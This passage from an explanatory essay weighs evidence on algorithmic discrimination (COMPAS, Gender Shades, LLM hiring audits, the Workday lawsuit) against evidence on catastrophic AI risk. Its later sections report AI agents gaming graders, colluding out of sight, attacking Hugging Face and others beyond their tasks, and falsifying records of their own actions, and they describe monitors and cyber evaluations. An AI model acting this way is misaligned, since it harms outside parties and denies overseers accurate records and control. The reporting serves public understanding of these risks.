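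The method is harder to apply to AI that would transform every part of society, because analysts can no longer hold the surrounding institutions fixed. Lazar still believes that such systems may fall within the horizon, since the same companies would probably build them on similar designs, but he concedes that reasonable experts disagree. He also considers the distraction claim an empirical question.

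In *Whose future?*, Böhnert examined writing on long-term governance, mainly about the environment, and found that it often relies on a single "we" who know the problem, cope with it and stand to lose from it. He drew his explanation from the theorist of science Ludwik Fleck, who described how a community of experts comes to share a "thought style". Its members learn to see some things as problems and to dismiss others as irrelevant, and they can hardly notice the style from inside. Böhnert's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose critics say that it marginalises Indigenous knowledge and often includes local communities only symbolically.

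He also disputed the assumption that the worst lies ahead for everyone. With Native Americans in mind, the scholar Lawrence Gross has asked what happens to a society that has already been through an apocalypse. They have already experienced collapse and the loss of self-rule, and the effects continue.

Böhnert didn't write about AI, but his criticism applies to some of the language used to discuss it. People who speak of "humanity's long-term potential" rarely say who worked out what that potential is. He recommends that planners give marginalised people real authority over which futures count as problems, rather than only consulting them, and that planners drop the abstract "we" altogether. Dropping "we" seems too strong for extinction, where the word would accurately describe the victims. It would still misdescribe who took the risk, because a small number of companies and governments decide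 how fast to build frontier models.

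## Audits and lawsuits: evidence of discrimination by systems in use

Most of what supporters of the fairness agenda know about algorithmic discrimination comes from audits. An auditor collects a system's decisions about people, sorts those people into groups, and compares how often each group received a good outcome or a mistaken decision. What the auditor can learn depends mainly on how much access they have to the system and its data.

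Someone with only an ordinary user's access can still run a paired test, a method economists have long used to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Such tests are cheap to run on language models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on features such as income and credit score and differed only in the applicant's name. If a model keeps answering the two versions differently, the name is the obvious explanation.

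Auditors who work from records of real decisions have a harder comparison to make, because real applicants differ in experience and in many other ways. American employment regulators start with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. They find adverse impact when the ratio is below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The hiring tool that passed women at 0.6 times the rate of men falls below that threshold, but the employer can still defend it by showing that the job requires what the tool measures.

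The two methods correspond to two legal concepts. Auditors use paired tests to look for disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification, and auditors can usually detect it only in real records. A program that gives identical applicants identical answers can still have a disparate impact, for example by penalising gaps in employment.

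### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica audited COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes it as one of the most popular scores in the United States. The journalists chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state's strong open-records laws let them request two years of scores. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset covers people arrested in 2013 or 2014 and follows them until March 2016.

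Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that, in a sample of more than 7,000 people, police arrested 61% of those COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend. Only 20% of the people it expected to commit violent crimes did so. The overall error rate was about the same for Black and White defendants, but the types of error differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants.

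Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true at once. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. In both groups, 80% of the people a program flags do reoffend (its precision), and it flags 80% of those who reoffend (its hit rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
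|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A judge who sees a flag can trust it equally in either group. But a person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to get one. The general relation, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 with COMPAS as her example, is

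false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × hit rate,

where p is the base rate, the share of the group that will reoffend. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If the other two factors are equal, the false positive rates have to differ.

Adjusting the program only moves the inequality elsewhere. Suppose an engineer raises group B's false positive rate to 20%, so that the program wrongly flags 16 of the group's 80 non-reoffenders. If the hit rate stays the same, only half of the group's 32 flags are correct. Restoring 80% precision would require 64 correct flags, but the group has only 20 reoffenders. If she instead lowered group A's false positive rate to 5% and kept its precision at 80%, the program would catch only 10 of that group's 50 reoffenders, down from 40. Precision, hit rates and false positive rates can all be equal across the groups only if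 the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. Even a perfect program would clear 50% of group A and 80% of group B, an impact ratio of about 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters most, and that can't be settled mathematically. When a flag can keep a person in jail, there is a strong case for putting false positives first, since courts are supposed to avoid punishing people for things they didn't do. A separate threshold for each race would equalise false positive rates, but it would treat two people with the same score differently because of race, which American law often forbids. Legislators can also question the base rates, because COMPAS researchers counted arrests, and if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will find more crime there. Or they can change the consequences, so that a flag leads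 to help getting to court instead of detention, and a mistake does the defendant much less harm.

Two months after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the tool, provided that the reports they read warned them of its limitations.

### Two audits that led to repairs

Companies responded faster to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by both skin tone and sex. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Error rates for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have understated the problem.

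All three companies released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, and these still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Public pressure evidently worked much better on the companies that auditors had named than on their competitors.

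The health-care audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) needed far more access. American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, and the researchers obtained one hospital's scores and its patients' medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The program did not use race. Its designers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need, and hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

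A paired test that changed only a patient's race would have missed the fault, because race was not one of the program's inputs. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, telling it to show that the program was free of racial bias or stop using it.

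### Language models and identical applicants

Employers now use language models to read applications, and most of the evidence no longer fits the expectation that these models simply copy human prejudice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, and the model had to decide yes or no on a phone interview.

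The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applications in most pairs the same answer. In 953 pairs it chose only the one with the White-sounding name and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Most newer models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

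Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected in the later stages of training and have since moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. They also count a preference for either group as unequal treatment, so the newer results don't show that the newer models are fair.

The way an auditor asks a model to judge applicants may matter as much as the applicant's name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models scored applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. About two of the 36 planned comparisons between groups would look significant by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for this. But the first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places, an effect at least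 comparable to any racial difference in the same ranking task.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the data to check that their method could detect bias. It reliably detected large disparities but not small ones. Hiring was the only area where their ranking tests could rule out a penalty as large as an earlier study had reported. They also asked the models afterwards what the requests had been for. When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models described the exercise as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. An employer who relies on such a transparent test may learn little about how the model handles ordinary CVs. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore varied the quality of the applications in their main ranking test, which hid its purpose much better.

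Names are also a weak signal. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes experiments on six freely downloadable models in which the prompts stated the candidate's race or sex outright.

When a job advert stressed ambition and dominance, the models gave women lower scores, and more cooperative wording partly reversed this. The models also gave non-White candidates lower scores when adverts used coded exclusionary language. The effect came mainly from the explicit label, which real CVs seldom include, so the effect may be much smaller in practice.

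The evidence on lending and health is more limited. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked language models to act as loan officers. Given only a short description of the applicant, three models produced racial gaps in interest rates at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points that an earlier study found in mortgage lending. More financial detail generally narrowed the gaps. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four downloadable models and found no difference by race or sex that remained after statistical correction, although researchers have documented such differences in how people assess pain. The test used only six written cases, and one apparent pattern was due to a single name.

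### Hiring and lending systems in use

An experiment on a language model alone leaves out real applicants, the employer's settings and the rest of the product. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer to real use. It draws on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, obtained from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who play like a group of at least 50 of the client's current employees.

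Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.80, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But people apply for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

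This happened although the games contain no names and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The pymetrics applicants, unlike those in paired tests, were not identical on paper, and the models gave weight to differences that were unevenly spread between racial groups. This explains how paired tests of language models can find almost no racial disparity while an audit of real decisions finds a good deal. The audit did not test whether the differences the models used predict good work.

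When many employers use the same vendor, a poor game result can also count against an applicant in later applications, because the vendor keeps results on file for 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions. Discrimination law would offer little help to people rejected in this way if they didn't belong to a protected group.

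Lending audits can produce surprising results when the auditor has enough access to the system. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 loans from an American online lending platform, along with every variable the platform used to estimate risk, and compared how profitable the loans were across groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same, and a group whose loans are unusually profitable is probably paying too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

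So the platform seems to have charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. Black borrowers lost the lender more money on average, and riskier borrowers pay higher rates, so an auditor who compared only average interest rates would probably have suspected bias against them. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues had to rebuild the risk model, and they had to rely on estimates of each borrower's race and sex. They found that including race and sex in the model would correct the errors, but fair lending law forbids lenders to use either. Here, choosing between fairness measures means choosing between accurate prices for each group and a model that ignores group membership.

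### Where the court cases stand

The most closely watched lawsuit concerns Workday, a company whose software employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued it in 2023. He says employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Unlike most plaintiffs in discrimination cases, he sued the vendor rather than the employers. Workday denies the claims and says its technology assesses only qualifications.

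For the age claim, Mobley must show a significant disparate impact on older applicants, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The order allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join, but at that stage Judge Rita Lin had to decide only whether his allegations were plausible. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have the case dismissed, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Claims under California law could go ahead even for applicants outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from there, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm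 Duane Morris.

In September the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class, covering race, sex and disability as well as age. They argued that separate lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that Lin will hold a hearing in March on the larger class. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

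Much of the Workday case now depends on whether the software affected applicants to different employers in the same way. Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and that most never switched on the feature that matches skills in a CV to those in an advert, one of three in dispute. Lin reasoned in 2025 that the system either had a disparate impact on older applicants or did not, so their claims would succeed or fail together. The pymetrics figures complicate both sides' arguments, because they show that one vendor's models can disadvantage a racial group at many employers, but also that there was no such effect for most positions.

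Workday told the court in January that the federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive noted that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. If Workday wins on this point, the applicants suing over age could lose their federal claim even if the statistics show a large disparity. A 2025 executive order turned federal agencies away from disparate-impact cases, so private plaintiffs are now the ones pursuing them, as Duane Morris pointed out.

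If the case reaches trial, the court could settle questions that no auditor has the authority to answer. It can compel Workday to hand over internal records and let opposing experts challenge each other's statistics. It can decide whether the tool caused the rejections, whether a business need justified it, and whether the vendor or the employer is responsible. It can also order compensation, whereas an auditor can only report a disparity and rely on others to act.

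Many cases end before a court decides whether the software was unlawful. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had uncovered this by applying twice with different birth dates, in effect a single paired test. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders in the disputed way.

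Lawsuits over hiring software remain rare. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used AI. Employers have a growing reason to run their own audits. Since October 2025, California agencies investigating a complaint may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, according to the National Law Review (2026). Colorado replaced its broader statute before it took effect, while a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI was pending.

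### What auditors cannot see

Audit findings go out of date quickly in this field. The pymetrics study appeared in 2026, but its applications end in December 2022. Someone who had tested only GPT-3.5-turbo would have drawn the wrong conclusion about nearly every later model. A company can also change its software the day after an audit, which allows it to fix problems but means that any certificate of fairness is soon out of date.

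The known cases are a poor guide to how common discrimination is, because which systems get examined depends on access. ProPublica went to Florida because its records were open, and a worse program in a county with secretive courts might never have attracted attention. Pymetrics agreed that it could not edit or veto the research on its data, but companies with something to hide are presumably less willing to sign such an agreement. Even in the Pymetrics case, the researchers' access to the data expired at the end of 2025, so others cannot easily check the work.

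Auditors also find only the disparities they look for. About 60% of pymetrics applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had done so. They also did not study disability. Small groups are the first to be left out of the statistics, as are people who belong to a combination of groups, such as older disabled women, even though *Gender Shades* found its largest errors in a combination.

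All of these methods need a supply of past decisions, or at least a decision that an auditor can repeat thousands of times. They work for hiring, but not for a harm that has never occurred, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help, because there are no cases to sort into groups and no error rate to calculate. This probably helps explain why only 0.4% of the AI safety papers classified in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used audits as evidence. The fact that no such disaster has happened is weak reassurance when the systems that might cause one are new.

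## Forecasts, model tests and incidents: evidence of catastrophic risk

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to study, supporters of the preparedness agenda rely on forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, tests of what today's models can do, and smaller-scale incidents. Much of this evidence dates from 2026, and people who accept it still disagree about whether it points towards a catastrophe.

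### When experts expect advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. In April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

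If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without this condition. The median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 is 80%. If one treats the medians as a single person's forecast, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%) and about 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

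The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects faster progress. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in August, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

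| Who | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Experts | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2028 |
| General public | The same | 2037 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the milestones, since software engineers could lose their jobs long before a machine outperforms lawyers and accountants. But forecasters also disagree about speed, and the evidence so far supports those who expected faster progress. The eight-hour milestone uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. When the survey opened,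 the best model managed 1.5 hours at 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute calculates that METR's figure has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or six months. If the trend held, models would reach eight hours before the end of 2026, several years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

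These dates are not forecasts of catastrophe, and the closest the survey comes to one is a question about the size of AI's impact, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave an 11% chance, and superforecasters an 8.5% chance, that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans, the top of the scale. That level might include either a technology that cured most diseases or one that killed everybody. Most experts (57.5%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, which is compatible with a small chance of disaster.

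### Whether such forecasts are too unreliable for policy

AlgorithmWatch complains that estimates of extinction risk pass off personal judgement as measured frequency, and people with quite different politics support that complaint. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who favour technological progress and spent years disputing environmentalists' predictions of collapse ask forecasters to spell out the route to disaster and the assumptions behind each number. They cite a 2025 study by the think tank RAND, which tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but kept a scenario in which AI secretly makes potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The two writers ask why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't also build warheads. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war could kill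 hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

Events rarely show which estimate of catastrophic risk was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% per century and another at 0.1%, both spread evenly over time. The first would give a decade without catastrophe a probability of about 99%, and the second 99.99%. Such a decade would therefore provide almost no reason to prefer either estimate. Forecasts of capability are much easier to check, as the METR question showed within weeks, but someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at judging whether civilisation will survive.

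The wording of questions adds to the error. The Forecasting Research Institute settles some of its questions by asking what the panel will believe at a later date, and readers can easily mistake the answer for the probability of the event itself. The institute revised its report after a critic pointed out such an error, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question has the same form, because it asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

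This is a strong argument against quoting any single figure for the risk of doom, but a weaker one against using probabilities in policy, because many decisions come out the same across a wide range of estimates. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A testing programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the annual risk exceeds 0.1%. A pause in development that costs $500 billion a year and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the annual risk exceeds 10%. These figures are invented, but under them, all forecasters who put the annual risk between 0.1% and 10% should support the testing and reject the pause.

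If the loss is a thousand times larger, as it could be for someone who counts future generations, the pause is worth its cost at an annual risk of only 0.01%. So people who disagree about expensive measures often disagree as much about the size of the loss as about the forecast.

### How a test result becomes a duty

Developers avoid some of this uncertainty by tying their obligations to what a model can do. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the framework lists high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and biological threats, and sets the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's staff test each model and assign it a level, with higher levels requiring stronger safeguards.

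A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities for GPT-6 Astra, then still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions throughout training and testing.

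The confirmation came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but the score was hard to interpret because the model could have seen the answers in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

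The designation obliged OpenAI to guard against malicious users and, during training as well as after release, against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks in the summer, and it delayed its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slower pace to the Astra results and the Hugging Face breach.

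Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can stop a task. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitors may also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

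These safeguards are imperfect. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the estimate shows why refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI also has other defences, such as monitoring suspicious accounts.

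Restricting access also delays the spread of a model's abilities for only a limited time. In July, AISI found that leading models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, people with no contract with OpenAI could have something like Astra's abilities in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. Legislators have begun to turn such frameworks into legal obligations, but developers still largely judge the evidence themselves. OpenAI did accept real disadvantages in this case, including delays to its most valuable product. One example can't establish that it would do the same if a competitor were about to overtake it.

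### What government testers found

AISI gives models isolated hacking tasks and estimates the longest one a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

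The figures for the best models are the least certain. Only six tasks in the set take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To make results comparable over time, AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into over many steps. The first two had no active defences, and the model started with access to the network. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, is a well-protected network with no planted route for an attacker.

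| Range | Results published | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | May 2026 | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the range. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. Given only a goal, the model ran experiments and built its own tools to reach it, behaviour AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

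The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or a human assistant could improve their performance, but it would be misleading about the danger to a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. All twelve attempts succeeded, but they were all attacks on the same network, so they are strong evidence only about that network.

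Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He also thought that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

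Testing what a model will do is harder than testing what it can do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct because the situations differed, so a developer who relied on the first test alone would have missed the behaviour found in the second.

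AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This makes high scores harder to interpret, because a model that cheats may lack the skill being tested. The cheating can also be a reason for concern in itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when a large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools to help them read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

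OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had been given tasks that errors in the benchmark made impossible. They began to share the work of finding ways to fool the program that graded them. Some risked their own scores on experiments to gain information for the group. The attack grew out of this effort and seems to have been intended mainly to learn how the grading program worked. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions,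 and about 7% of the records examined contained successful small-scale falsifications.

Wijk and colleagues covered only the week of the attack, so they did not examine earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and they describe the AI tools they used for the analysis as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that wanting to encourage other companies to invite investigators affected some of their editing decisions.

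The account in Breakthrough Journal is less alarming. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with its commercial safeguards switched off. The two writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They compare such tests to prototype flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to extremes to find out where it will fail, and argue that every high-profile incident has involved systems under test.

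Much of this explanation is compatible with the METR findings, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. An agent does not need a will of its own to break into a company, and a habit learned from badly designed rewards can be hard to detect and remove. The comparison with test flights is also flawed in one respect, because this test harmed someone who had not agreed to take part. The argument is stronger for released products. OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that its commercial safeguards would have prevented the breach, though no outsider has confirmed this.

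The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances. The second question matters most for catastrophic risk. The July attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so it offers little evidence of how they would have reacted to a determined attempt to stop them.

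### From accidents in testing to attacks on governments

Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of a test. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of the work around the start of October. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reported another case that same week.

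Since then, most of the news has been about people using AI to carry out attacks. The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October and took several applications offline. In November its spokesman confirmed that the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). He had no evidence of a breach affecting the Commission's staff as a whole. Some digital tools were still offline four weeks after the attack (Associated Press, *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*, 2026).

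An AI-powered attack interrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Canada then reported suspected AI-powered intrusions into its government networks, whose targets included a portal for import and export permits, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks*.

Two dangers that people used to discuss as future ones have now occurred and claimed victims. AI agents have ignored the limits of their task and attacked outsiders, and attackers have used AI to disrupt public services. The harm can also reach the people whom the fairness agenda is meant to protect, since an attack on the pensions department's website can obstruct a benefits claimant just as a biased program can.

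No catastrophe has happened yet. For the behaviour seen in July to lead to one, agents would have to keep operating after their developer tried to shut them down, defeat human defenders, and reach systems whose failure would kill large numbers of people. The incidents make the first part of that sequence more credible, but we cannot calculate the probability of the rest from them.

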